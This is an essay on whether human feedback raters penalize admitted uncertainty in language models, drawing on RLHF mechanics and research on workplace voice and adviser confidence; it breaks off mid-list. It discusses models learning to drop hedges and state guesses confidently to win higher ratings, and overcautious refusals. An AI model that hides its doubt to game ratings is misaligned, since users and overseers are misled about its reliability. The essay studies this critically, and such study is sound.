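# Do human feedback raters penalize "I don't know" the way organizations punish bad news?

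## How answers are rated, and when "I don't know" is the right one

Large language models generate text by predicting what comes next, and companies tune them to answer questions and carry out tasks. Part of this tuning relies on people, called raters, who compare two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A model trained on these choices shifts toward the kind of answers raters tend to pick, in both style and content. If raters mark down "I don't know" even when the model had no way to find the answer, training pushes models toward guesses that sound confident.

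OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, uses the example question "What is the MD5 hash of the string 'hello'?" MD5 is a procedure that turns any text into a string of 32 characters, which nobody can guess from the text. The right string for "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so a model may well have memorized it. Here are four possible replies. The first gives only the right string. The second gives the same string after the words "If I remember correctly". The third says that it isn't sure and recommends a tool that computes hashes. The fourth gives a wrong 32-character string with no hint of doubt.

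A rater who has run the tool can easily rank the replies from best to worst: a plain right answer, a hedged right answer, "I'm not sure" and a plain wrong answer. OpenAI ranks outcomes in the same order, with a hedged wrong answer between no answer and a confident wrong one. To a rater who hasn't run the tool, the best and worst replies look alike because both are stated without hedging.

Even a rater who knows the right answer can't judge the third reply without knowing whether the model could have answered, and the text doesn't show that. If a model has memorized the hash of "hello", withholding it is unhelpful. For "gremlin", whose hash a model is unlikely to have memorized, OpenAI gives "I'm not sure" plus a pointer to the tool as the correct reply. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem when they tried to measure honesty in *Training language models to follow instructions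 with human feedback*. They could not observe a model's "belief" about the answer to compare it with the output, so they measured truthfulness instead.

Hedges are even harder to rate, because one answer can't show whether a hedge was well chosen. If a model says "I'm about 70% sure" before a hundred answers and seventy are right, the hedge was appropriate every time, including for the thirty wrong answers. This match between stated confidence and the share of right answers is called calibration, and a rater who sees one prompt at a time can't see it.

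### From a comparison to a trained model

Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and their description of the method remains the standard account. They hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. Each comparison becomes a record with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, and a collection of these records is called preference data.

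Some developers ask raters how much better one answer is, on a five- or eight-point scale, but commonly reduce the reply to a binary choice before training, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative. When both answers are wrong and one is hedged, the recorded choice shows which one the rater preferred, but not that both are false. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Random disagreement cancels out over thousands of comparisons, but a bias that most raters share, such as a mild dislike of "I'm not sure", does not.

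Next, developers fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the canonical version derives from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives every answer a score r and sets the chance that a rater picks A over B to the logistic function of the difference in scores:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

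If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater chooses either one is 50%. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Only differences in score matter, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as likely as possible. For each pair, the training loss is −log P(chosen over rejected), which is large when the reward model scored the rejected answer well above the chosen one.

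The formula can also be used to infer scores from choices. Suppose raters compare the same answer with and without "I'm not sure, but I think", and choose the version without it 60% of the time. The formula then puts that version's score higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. This difference is an uncertainty penalty, the amount by which expressing doubt lowers an answer's score when its correctness is held fixed.

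In the last step the model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model, weighted by a coefficient β, to keep the model from exploiting quirks of the reward model. Even with this penalty, training can greatly amplify small preferences. At the optimum, the odds of one answer over another equal the starting odds multiplied by e^(difference in reward/β). With the 60–40 preference above and β set, for illustration, at 0.1, the odds of the plain wording rise by a factor of about 58. A model that began by hedging half of its answers would end up hedging fewer than 2% of them. Real training stops short of the optimum, and a real reward model is only an approximation, so this calculation is not a forecast,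 but it shows how a slight preference among raters could become a consistent habit in a model.

The comparisons now come from both human raters and AI judges, which are language models that many teams prompt to compare answers. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

### Abstention, hedging and policy refusal

Studies of how models decline to answer often group different behaviors under one name. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as refusal to answer and includes "I don't know", expressions of uncertainty and refusals over potential harm. It classes a reply like "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention. That definition suits a survey but is too broad for a question about raters, who may have quite different reasons to dislike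 each behavior.

Abstention, in the narrower sense used here, means giving no answer because the model does not know or cannot tell. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses the word similarly, for queries that a model cannot reliably resolve. A hedged answer still gives an answer but expresses doubt about it. In a policy refusal, the model declines a request as harmful or improper, without admitting ignorance. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to build a spherical bomb with a radius of one meter and asks for its volume. The model should decline, even though it can do the school geometry required. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline when the documents supplied to them are unreliable, also distinguishes its subject from policy refusals and verbal expressions of doubt.

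Abstentions and policy refusals can read almost the same. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 matched sets of prompts from templates such as "How can I find the phone number for [target]?" The target was either fictional, so that there was nothing to know, or real and sensitive, so that the model ought not to help. They measured how the model's internal activity shifted between each kind of prompt and a harmless, answerable counterpart. The two shifts pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most (1 would mean identical directions). Later layers carried more of what distinguished the two.

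*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) reports a compatible result from changing a small open model's internal activity. The experiments used prompts that a model should decline: ambiguous questions (such as when the film *Casino Royale* came out, without saying which one), questions about a novel that doesn't exist, and requests for help with something harmful. Pushing the model's activity along the direction for one of these reasons to decline also changed how often it declined for the others.

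If these behaviors share a mechanism, ratings aimed at one could change another. Raters who rightly mark down an overcautious policy refusal might make a model less willing to say "I don't know", even if nobody had rated an honest "I don't know". Neither study tested this, since both looked at finished models and not at the effect of ratings, but the possibility is a reason to distrust any figure that combines policy refusals with "I don't know" answers.

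### When a lower rating counts as a bias

Some penalty for admitted doubt is fair, because a user who reads "I think it was 1987" has to check it, and a user who gets no answer has to look elsewhere. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but such a model is useless. Itai and colleagues count abstention on answerable questions as a fault, and Ouyang and colleagues list long hedging answers to simple questions among InstructGPT's mistakes. How a model abstains also matters. Under OpenAI's rules, a model shown a blurry photo of a pill bottle should say that it can't make out the label and ask for the name of the medication. Both a bare "I can't answer that" and a guess of ibuprofen break the rules.

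So it proves little that raters like direct answers better than doubtful ones. For hedged answers, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, state a usable standard. The rating should fall, or at least not rise, in this order:

right and direct ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

Expressing doubt may lower the rating of a right answer, but it should never lower the rating of a wrong one, and even a hedged right answer should rate above any wrong answer. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested do not rank answers this way.

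The standard applies to a judge who can do the task. A rater who can't check an answer may reason that people and models hedge more when they are wrong, and so treat a hedge as evidence of error. That inference can be sound for a single answer, but training on the resulting ratings is harmful, because the easiest way for a model to earn a higher rating is to drop the hedge without changing the answer. The more training rewards this, the less later raters can infer from a confident tone.

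Abstention needs a different yardstick, since there is no answer whose correctness could be held fixed. Score a right answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c, where c is the cost of an error. A model with probability p of being right expects p − (1 − p)c from answering. That beats the zero for abstaining only when

p > c/(1 + c)

If a right answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3 (c = 3), and "I don't know" scores 0, the threshold for answering is 75%. A model that is 90% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and should answer. At 75%, the expected score is 0. At 60%, it is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so "I don't know" is the better reply even though an answer would more likely be right than wrong. A penalty of 1 point puts the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%, and with no penalty a model should always guess.

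No single value of c is correct. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) observe that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator. A rater who prefers a 60% guess to an abstention might be biased, or might just think the stakes are low. But no positive value of c justifies choosing an answer known to be wrong over an honest "I don't know".

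The same arithmetic can include hedged answers, which turns the ranking from the *Model Spec* into a rule for when to answer plainly, hedge or abstain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hedged answer scores +0.8 if right, because the user has to check it, and −0.5 if wrong, because the user had a warning. A plain answer still scores +1 if right and −3 if wrong. Then abstaining is best when the chance of being right is below about 38%, hedging is best from there to about 93%, and answering plainly is best above that. Raters whose scores followed these values would reward each of the three replies in the range where it is best.

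A reward model's scores can be used to estimate how heavily raters actually penalize wrong answers. Suppose its average scores for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions are R, W and A, with R above W. A language model that maximizes reward should then answer whenever its probability of being right, p, exceeds (A − W)/(R − W). Scores of 2, 0 and 0.5 put the threshold at 25%, which means that, compared with abstaining, an error is a third as bad as a right answer is good. If raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, R and W will be close together. If both are also above A, the threshold falls below zero and the language model maximizes reward by always answering.

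Organizational researchers use "voice" to mean employees volunteering ideas, concerns or problems to someone who could act on them, and "silence" to mean keeping these to themselves. They have found that managers sometimes rate employees lower for speaking up. The hypothesis is that human feedback raters similarly mark down a model's admitted doubt by more than its lower usefulness warrants, and that models trained on those ratings learn to withhold it.

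## How organizations treat employees who bring bad news

Whether a manager punishes employees for speaking up doesn't always determine whether they stay silent. Employees who learned caution under an earlier boss may give few warnings even to a manager who welcomes them, and others may keep warning a manager who resents it because they think their job requires it.

### How managers rate employees who speak up

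*The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) compared challenging voice, which means speaking up to change accepted policies or practices, with supportive voice, which means speaking up to defend them. According to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, the first of its three studies drew on 281 store managers and their supervisors in 281 restaurants. Employees who spoke up in support got better performance ratings, and those who challenged were more often rated as poor performers.

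That pattern alone doesn't show punishment, because employees who challenge a lot might really be worse at their jobs, or might work in restaurants where more goes wrong. Burris therefore ran an experiment in which 45 MBA students, executive MBA students and working professionals played the manager and read about an employee who either challenged or supported current practice. They rated challengers as less loyal, more threatening and worse at the job than supporters, and said they were less likely to adopt challengers' ideas.

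In the third study, 51 teams of four undergraduates decided how a small bookstore chain should supply its new music department. Each student had a role, such as chief of operations or central warehouse manager. Members who challenged more tended to get lower performance ratings and less support for their suggestions.

Burris found that perceived threat and perceived loyalty both helped to explain these reactions, though in different ways. Managers may feel threatened when a challenge calls their own decisions into question, and they may also see the challenge as a sign that the employee lacks commitment.

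In the experiment with prepared materials, participants had no work record to go on, so hidden differences in competence can't explain the lower ratings. The ratings may still have been fair, because challenging current practice is different advice from defending it, and defending it is sometimes better advice. Burris's studies didn't control for the quality of the advice, which would be the equivalent of holding an answer's correctness fixed.

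An experiment on auditors in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (2016) comes closer. Brazel, Jackson and colleagues had audit supervisors evaluate a staff member who noticed something odd in a client's accounts and spent time investigating it. The decision to investigate was equally sound in every version, but supervisors gave lower ratings when the investigation found no error. A rater evaluating a well-judged hedge on an answer that turns out to be right is in a similar position, because the doubt had a downside and, in hindsight, no visible benefit.

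### Suggestions and warnings

Challenging voice is a broader category than bad news. For example, a proposal to open an hour earlier challenges current practice but contains no warning. Many later studies follow Liang, Farh and Farh (2012) in distinguishing promotive voice, which suggests ways to improve how the organization works, from prohibitive voice, which raises concerns about practices or incidents that could harm it. MacMillan et al. (2020) describe this as the difference between pointing out opportunities and pointing out risks, and note that listeners can find either one challenging.

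Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine (2017), in *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms*, pooled earlier studies and found a moderate positive association between constructive voice as a whole and job performance. The association was no longer significant once they controlled for how well people did their core tasks and how much they helped out beyond their formal duties. So employees who speak up may get good ratings largely because they are good workers in other ways. Promotive voice was associated with better job performance, and prohibitive voice with worse.

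This result can be consistent with Burris, even though a promotive suggestion also challenges the status quo, because the two studies made different comparisons. Burris compared employees who challenged current practice with employees who defended it, while Chamberlin and colleagues asked whether people who make more suggestions, or give more warnings, have higher or lower performance. A manager could prefer employees who defend current practice to those who suggest changes, and still prefer those who suggest changes to those who say nothing.

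Newton (2018), a co-author of the meta-analysis, concludes in the dissertation *Expanding our Understanding of Constructive Voice* that leaders may see employees who lean toward warnings as worse performers. This result is a correlation, and it could also arise because unhappy or struggling employees complain more. Newton also points out that researchers often measure voice by asking leaders how often their subordinates speak up. If the same manager also rates performance, dislike of an employee can affect both answers.

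Warnings can benefit an organization more than the employees who give them, which makes it harder to argue that managers rate warnings lower because they are useless. In 2017, Li, Liao and colleagues reported that promotive voice (suggesting improvements) predicted gains in team productivity, while prohibitive voice (warning about problems) predicted gains in safety. Detert, Burris and colleagues (2013) reported in *Voice Flows to and around Leaders* that the effect of a message on a unit depends on whom it reaches.

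A larger study found that employees who spoke up were not always punished. In *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* (2013), Burris, Detert and Romney asked 7,578 employees of a national restaurant chain and their 335 general managers how much the employees spoke up. They compared the answers with the employees' performance ratings and with whether they left involuntarily. Employees did well when they and their managers agreed that they spoke up a lot. They did worse when they rated how much they spoke up higher than their managers rated it, and better when they rated it lower.

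One explanation is that managers reward voice only if they notice it and see it as a contribution. Another is that managers remember more contributions from employees they already like. The results fit both explanations, and the study measured helpful voice in general, not warnings specifically. Still, it is evidence against the simple claim that managers punish anyone who speaks up.

### When a manager feels threatened

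If threat partly explains the lower ratings, insecure managers should react worse. Fast, Burris and Bartel tested this in *Managing to Stay in the Dark* (2014). At a multinational oil and gas company, managers who doubted their own ability to manage asked for less input, and their employees spoke up less. In a separate experiment, participants who were made to feel less capable in a managerial role were less inclined to seek input and gave lower ratings to an employee who spoke up. The employee's message was the same in each condition, so the quality of the suggestion can't explain the difference in ratings.

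An audience can also make a suggestion threatening. The RSM business school in Rotterdam describes two earlier lines of thought about what happens when an employee speaks up in public instead of one-on-one, one about accountability and the other about a manager's wish to protect their image. In *Keeping It Between Us*, Isaakyan, Sherf and colleagues found support for the second. Managers were more willing to back suggestions they heard in private. A summary from Maryland Smith (2021), the University of Maryland's business school, adds that personal relationships influence managers' reactions, so managers may miss what people outside their inner circle have to say. One of the researchers, Subra Tangirala, advises employees to raise ideas in private, though RSM notes that colleagues then lose the chance to think about the idea together.

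Huang, Xu and colleagues (2018) found that managers' responses to promotive voice (suggesting improvements) and prohibitive voice (warning of problems) don't change linearly as an employee speaks up more, and that the quality of the relationship changes the pattern. A manager may therefore react better or worse to a fifth warning than to the first. Newton reports Kassing's related finding that people who repeatedly raised the same problem with their superiors annoyed them. Newton hypothesized that supervisors would stop listening, as the villagers did with the boy who cried wolf.

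### Disliking an innocent messenger

Managers have some reason to take a warning personally, since it may concern their own work. *Shooting the Messenger*, a 2019 paper by John, Blunden and Liu, reports 11 experiments on how people react to messengers when that reason is absent. In one, participants learned the result of a random drawing from a person who had no influence on it. Those who lost found the messenger less likable than those who won.

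In several follow-up studies, participants disliked the person who delivered bad news but not a bystander. This effect was distinct from disliking someone for saying something the participants disagreed with, and it was larger when the news was unexpected.

The paper attributes people's dislike of messengers to a wish to make sense of chance events. People who hear bad news look for someone responsible, and the messenger is close at hand. Participants who disliked the messenger more also tended to believe that the messenger wished them ill. When the experimenters made the messenger's good intentions clear, participants disliked the messenger less.

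These experiments are useful for thinking about raters because the participants were outside any office hierarchy, with no authority to defend and no continuing relationship with the messenger. But they rated likability, and a person can dislike a messenger and still judge the message accurate. A rater who follows instructions to choose the more truthful answer might choose it even if they dislike it. "I don't know" also differs somewhat from bad news about the world, because it disappoints the user by not providing an answer, and the model that gives the reply is also the source of that failure.

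### Why employees keep quiet

People avoid giving bad news even to strangers. In 1970 Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this reluctance the MUM effect, for "keeping mum about undesirable messages". In their experiment, participants learned that another student had received a phone call with either very good or very bad news from home, and had to pass on the message. They often mentioned that the news was good, but when it was bad they were more likely to say only that there had been a call.

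Rosen and Tesser's result left open whether people are reluctant to give bad news because they find it painful or because they worry about how they will look. Bond and Anderson tried to separate the two explanations in 1987. Participants gave another person a test and then had to report the score. They hesitated longer over a low score than a high one when the test taker could see them, but not when the test taker could not see them. This suggests that people hold back at least partly to manage how the listener sees them.

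In 2003 Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees, 85% of whom remembered at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. The most common reason was fear of getting a negative label, such as complainer or troublemaker, and of damaging relationships they valued. Some also thought that speaking up would change nothing. The sample was small and the memories may be selective, so the percentage can't be generalized to all workplaces. The interviews are better evidence of the reasons people give for staying silent.

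Some of those reasons don't come from anything a current boss has done. In 2011 Detert and Edmondson described five "implicit voice theories", beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted:

- The boss will identify with the current way of doing things and take criticism of it personally.
- One needs solid data or a solution before speaking up.
- One shouldn't go over the boss's head.
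- One shouldn't embarrass the boss in public.
- Speaking up will hurt one's career.

Across four studies, Detert and Edmondson found that these beliefs helped predict silence even after controlling for personality and work setting. So an employee can stay silent even when their manager would have welcomed the warning. The belief about solid data is the closest to language models, because it discourages employees from speaking when they are unsure. An early warning often rests on weak evidence, and waiting for proof can make it useless.

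Roddel (2019), in a University of Notre Dame article on the study by MacMillan and colleagues, reports that employees who have built up goodwill with a leader may not want to use it up by giving a warning. A good relationship can therefore keep employees silent even if nobody has threatened them.

RSM reports that speaking up, or "voice", and silence are independent, so counting how rarely someone speaks up doesn't measure silence. An employee can offer many ideas and hold back many others. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan found in 2021 that voice was more closely tied to employees' belief in their impact, and silence to their sense of safety. *When is silence golden* (2022), a meta-analysis of 168 samples with 63,134 employees, also shows that the factors linked to both voice and silence differ in how well they predict each. It links silence to leaders' behavior, personality and beliefs about the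 job, though such associations can't show which came first.

There is some evidence that employees adjust after speaking up. *Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025) reviewed 163 articles containing 238 studies of the consequences of speaking up. Employees tended to feel proud after making suggestions and anxious after giving warnings. Giving warnings also left them more depleted, and depleted employees tended to speak up less afterward. When managers turned down an idea, the employee who suggested it was more likely to think it was poor.

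Agreement from a manager can backfire too. In research that Nieberle and Fladerer describe, managers who liked a suggestion sometimes assigned the work to the employee who had made it, and the overloaded employee regretted speaking up. The reviewers caution that there is less research on warnings than on suggestions, and that its findings are partly contradictory. One study found that giving a warning in a meeting brought immediate relief.

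### When speaking up pays

The same literature also reports many rewards for speaking up. Newton cites earlier studies in which supervisors saw employees who spoke up as more effective. In Nieberle and Fladerer's review, people who spoke up usually reported more job satisfaction, more confidence in their abilities and better relationships with their managers. Much of this evidence comes from surveys, and confident employees with good managers may speak up more in the first place. Still, it would be wrong to assume that organizations generally punish employees for speaking up. The negative results mostly involve employees who warn of problems or challenge the person in charge.

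In experiments that Whiting, Maynes and colleagues published in 2012, people gave better evaluations to employees who proposed a solution along with the problem, and to those who had expertise and the listener's trust. The finding about solutions fits the gap between promotive and prohibitive voice, since a warning with a solution is partly a suggestion. A comparison of warnings with suggestions may therefore partly measure whether the listener got something to act on.

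According to *Say it as it is* (2019), a blunt, explicit suggestion is easier to understand than a hint or a question, but it may feel more threatening. The paper predicts that the speaker's politeness and credibility influence which effect matters more. Vague wording may make bad news less threatening by hiding the message, which is a problem for anyone who wants to soften the news and still be understood.

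Status affects who gets credit for speaking up. In *Who Gets Credit for Input?* (2015), Howell, Harrison and colleagues compared how much employees of a credit union said they spoke up with how much their managers thought they did. Managers more readily recognized input from employees with higher status, such as those who belonged to the ethnic majority or worked full time. If recognition leads to better ratings, as the restaurant study suggests, two employees can speak up equally and be rated differently.

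### Attempts to make speaking up safer

Psychological safety is the best-known proposed remedy. Amy Edmondson defined it in 1999 as a team's shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks, such as asking for help or admitting an error. In a 1996 study, she expected better-led hospital units to make fewer medication errors, but their recorded error rates were higher. The likely explanation was that their nurses were more willing to report and discuss mistakes, so an administrator who judged units by reported errors alone would have penalized the more candid ones.

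*The Bridge*, a review for practitioners from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, concludes that trust and psychological safety make people more comfortable speaking up by lowering the perceived risk. Newton finds the evidence less encouraging for warnings. Psychological safety has a significantly weaker link with prohibitive voice (warning about problems) than with promotive voice (suggesting improvements), and a leader's openness also seems to matter less for warnings. Most of these results come from surveys, which can't show that raising psychological safety would change behavior.

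A few randomized trials test changes in what leaders say. In one from 2014, Barzallo Salazar and colleagues had 55 medical students assist a senior surgeon in a simulated operation. At the start, the surgeon said a few words encouraging some students to speak up and discouraging others, and later made a deliberate mistake. In the encouraged group 82% spoke up, compared with 30% in the discouraged group. But the trial had no neutral group, so its results can't separate the effect of encouragement from that of discouragement. Speaking up to a stranger in a simulation also carries little risk to a student's career.

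A 2022 field experiment by Coutifaris and Grant is more informative about lasting effects. They randomly assigned some leaders to ask their teams for feedback and others to share criticism they had received. A year later, sharing criticism had raised psychological safety, but asking for feedback had not. Asking is easy for a leader, and employees may doubt that the request is sincere or see nothing change as a result. A leader who talks about their own shortcomings gives employees an example of candor that had no bad consequences.

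Training people to speak up seems less promising. In 2016 Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues reported a randomized experiment with 71 practicing anesthesiologists, some of whom attended a workshop on speaking up before facing situations that called for it in a simulated operating room. The workshop made no significant difference. One trial can't rule out that a better course would work, but we would expect this result if the obstacle is how others will react rather than a lack of skill.

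Organizations can also change the consequences of reporting a problem. Since 1976, NASA has run the US Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots or suspend their licenses. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing them. The FAA also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and meets certain other conditions. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

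The system has collected more than two million reports, which shows that people will report their own mistakes in large numbers under these rules, but without a comparison group nobody can say how many they would have reported anyway. The system's design addresses the fears that Milliken and colleagues recorded: the organization that reads the reports doesn't punish anyone, the reader can't attach a label to a name, and the reporter gets something in return. Pilots who make a mistake are protected only if they report it, which gives them a reason to be candid.

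Concern about colleagues' envy, as well as fear of superiors, may keep employees silent. Psych Safety's *Enviable Support* summarizes a 2026 study of employees whose managers favored their ideas. In a preregistered experiment with 194 participants, such favor greatly increased concern about colleagues' envy. Field studies in China, the United States and the United Kingdom linked this concern to silence, but only among people strongly inclined to avoid friction to protect themselves. Psychological safety didn't explain the effect. Employees might therefore still withhold some of what they know even if their organization stopped punishing them for speaking up and began rewarding them.

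### Four predictions for raters

If raters react to admitted uncertainty the way managers react to bad news, their choices should show four patterns. Testing each pattern requires comparing equally correct answers or, when a response abstains, assigning a value to errors.

If raters react as managers do, the penalty should depend on what a reply contains as well as its manner. Managers reacted differently to suggestions and warnings, and wording a warning politely doesn't make it a suggestion. Raters should therefore still prefer an answer the user can act on to a polite, fluent "I don't know", and a rater who can't check the answers may prefer a wrong one. An abstention that recommends a way to find out should be rated higher than a bare abstention, much as a problem raised with a solution is received better than a problem alone. If changing the tone of an abstention were enough to raise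 its rating to that of an answer, manner would be the better explanation.

The penalty should be larger when the person judging feels threatened. Most raters have little at stake when a model can't name the year of a battle, so the part of the workplace effect that comes from threat should be weak there. It should be stronger when a reply rejects the premise of their question or casts doubt on something they believe. The messenger experiments suggest that some penalty could remain without any threat, because the reply is disappointing. A test should vary threat separately from the uncertainty expressed in the reply, because a reply can contradict the rater with complete confidence.

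Raters probably penalize a model less when it gives a reason for its doubt than when it only apologizes, and less when they believe a capable system wrote the reply. Experiments on human advisers who admit doubt are closer to this case than studies of employees, because the person judging the adviser has asked for an answer. Raters who don't know which model they are judging have to infer how capable it is from the text, so an answer with one hedge might seem expert if it is detailed and weak if it is short.

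Finally, if the analogy holds, those who are judged will learn to keep quiet. Employees can learn this from rumor or from a former boss. A model has no career to protect, but training on ratings can produce a similar result by making low-rated replies less frequent. A model trained on ratings that penalize "I don't know" should therefore abstain and hedge less on questions it gets wrong than it did before that training. Counting expressions of doubt won't be enough to test this, because a model could hedge constantly on easy questions and still state its worst guesses plainly. Similarly, counting an employee's suggestions doesn't measure how much the employee leaves unsaid.

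## How people judge advisers who admit they are unsure

Most raters have no position that an AI model could threaten. They judge how good an answer is, much as a client judges a financial adviser or a juror judges a witness. Psychologists' experiments and economists' formal models of such judgments suggest that people can penalize admitted doubt without resenting it.

### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

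*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers, who had each estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three.

Price and Stone explain this with a "confidence heuristic", in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is more often on the right side of 50%. This assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose two advisers both pick the right direction for 70 stocks out of 100, but one says "70%" every time and the other says "90%". If we score each forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, so that 0 is perfect, the first adviser averages 0.21 and the second averages 0.25, the same score as saying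 "50%" every time.

The students' opinions of the advisers fit this explanation. The advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable they seemed and, in the third experiment, how many correct calls the students thought they had made. Wake Forest University's press release about the research, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), quotes Stone as saying that people make this inference "even when that is not the case".

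More thoughtful judges may not avoid the mistake. In Price and Stone's third experiment, students who scored higher on "need for cognition", a measure of how much they enjoy effortful thinking, seemed to prefer the overconfident adviser more strongly. Palmeira and Heath's *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (2025) reports nearly the opposite. In its experiments, reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The results may conflict because enjoying thought and stopping to question a first impression are different traits.

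Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers who make several predictions can seem more expert if their confidence varies across them, even if it is lower on average. Unlike a client who sees ten forecasts, a rater who sees one answer to each prompt can't notice this variation, so a model that hedges only where it should gets no credit for being selective.

Competition may add to the pressure to sound certain. *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* describes experiments in which advisers tried to sell their advice. Their overconfidence helped them make sales, and competing with other sellers made them more overconfident. Preference data also involve competition, since raters choose between answers.

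### When errors come to light

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) showed a limit to the confidence heuristic in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. In an experiment that *The Psychologist* describes, participants at first found a confident witness to a car accident more credible than a less confident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, participants found the less confident witness more credible.

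The mistake had nothing to do with the accident itself, but participants seem to have used it to judge how far they could trust each witness's confidence in the rest of the testimony. A witness who had expressed doubt about the mistaken detail had already warned them that it might be wrong.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney then ran two more experiments with opposing witnesses to a car accident. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom participants believed. The researchers conclude that people rely on confidence when they have no other information, but that credibility ultimately depends on whether a witness was justified in believing what they said. These participants judged more fairly than the audit supervisors who marked down a well-judged investigation because it found nothing.

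One plausible reason Price and Stone's students kept preferring the overconfident adviser is that calibration was harder to see than a witness's confident mistake, which people can notice without arithmetic. The Wake Forest experiments used 24 fictional stocks, and checking an adviser's calibration means comparing a long list of probabilities with what happened.

Raters are often in a worse position than either group, because they may never learn that an answer was wrong. When they don't, they have no reason to penalize the model for a confident error. If the witness results carry over, showing raters which claims are false should remove their preference for confident answers and also make them prefer a hedged error to an unhedged one, which is the ranking Fein and colleagues require.

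### "I'm not sure" and a range are different admissions

Studies that compare a confident adviser with a doubtful one often change both how sure the adviser sounds and how definite the advice is. Gaertig and Simmons separated the two in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), which reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. The participants predicted uncertain events, such as the results of sports games, after receiving advice. In nine of the studies they rated the quality of the advice, and in two they chose between advisers.

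Participants gave lower ratings to advisers who began with words like "I am not sure but" than to advisers who sounded confident. But they did not mark down advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who called one event "more likely" than another. In the two studies where participants chose between advisers, they were more likely to pick one who gave uncertain advice than one who gave certain advice.

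In one exception, reported in Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, participants disliked it when an adviser who otherwise seemed confident added "probably". So the difference between doubt about oneself and doubt about the event doesn't fully explain how people judge advisers. A vague qualifier may do worse than a number because the listener can't tell how much it weakens the advice.

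Later work also looked at whether people act on uncertain advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) asked participants to choose between their own forecast and an adviser's. In all but one study, participants chose the adviser's more often when it came with a confidence interval, though not every difference was statistically significant. In an interview published by DailyGood, the psychologist Zakary Tormala describes a study of restaurant reviews in which people would pay more for a meal after a favorable review from an expert who expressed uncertainty than after one from a certain expert.

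*"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024) reports nine studies in which 2,784 participants often trusted statements marked as certain less than plain ones. A plain answer may therefore be more persuasive than one with "I'm certain" added. An experiment that compares only "I'm certain" with "I'm not sure" can't show how either compares with saying nothing about confidence.

If raters react like these participants, they should penalize a model less for saying "Between 30,000 and 50,000 people attended" than for saying "I'm not sure, but I think about 40,000 people attended," and perhaps they won't penalize the range at all. The range describes the crowd rather than the speaker's state of mind, and it gives the user something to plan with.

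There are two reasons to be careful with this prediction. First, people know that sports results are uncertain, so a probability can seem like expertise. But the year of a treaty is a settled fact, so "70% likely to be 1648" may seem like ignorance, however precise it is. Second, every adviser in these studies gave some kind of forecast, so the results are weak evidence of how clients judge advisers who abstain.

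Rewarding ranges and probabilities could also teach a model to put numbers on its doubts without making those numbers better calibrated, because a rater can't judge calibration from one answer.

### Why workers tell the boss what the boss believes

Price and Stone's students misread confidence, but judges can also cause trouble without making any mistake. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows how employees come to agree with their supervisors when pay depends on the supervisor's own assessment of their work. The economist Robin Hanson sets out the basic model in a blog post, *Why Yes Men*:

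1. A boss needs to estimate some quantity. An employee can gather evidence about it, and the harder the employee works, the more accurate the evidence.
2. The boss wants to reward that work but will never learn the true value. All the boss has for comparison is a rougher estimate of their own.
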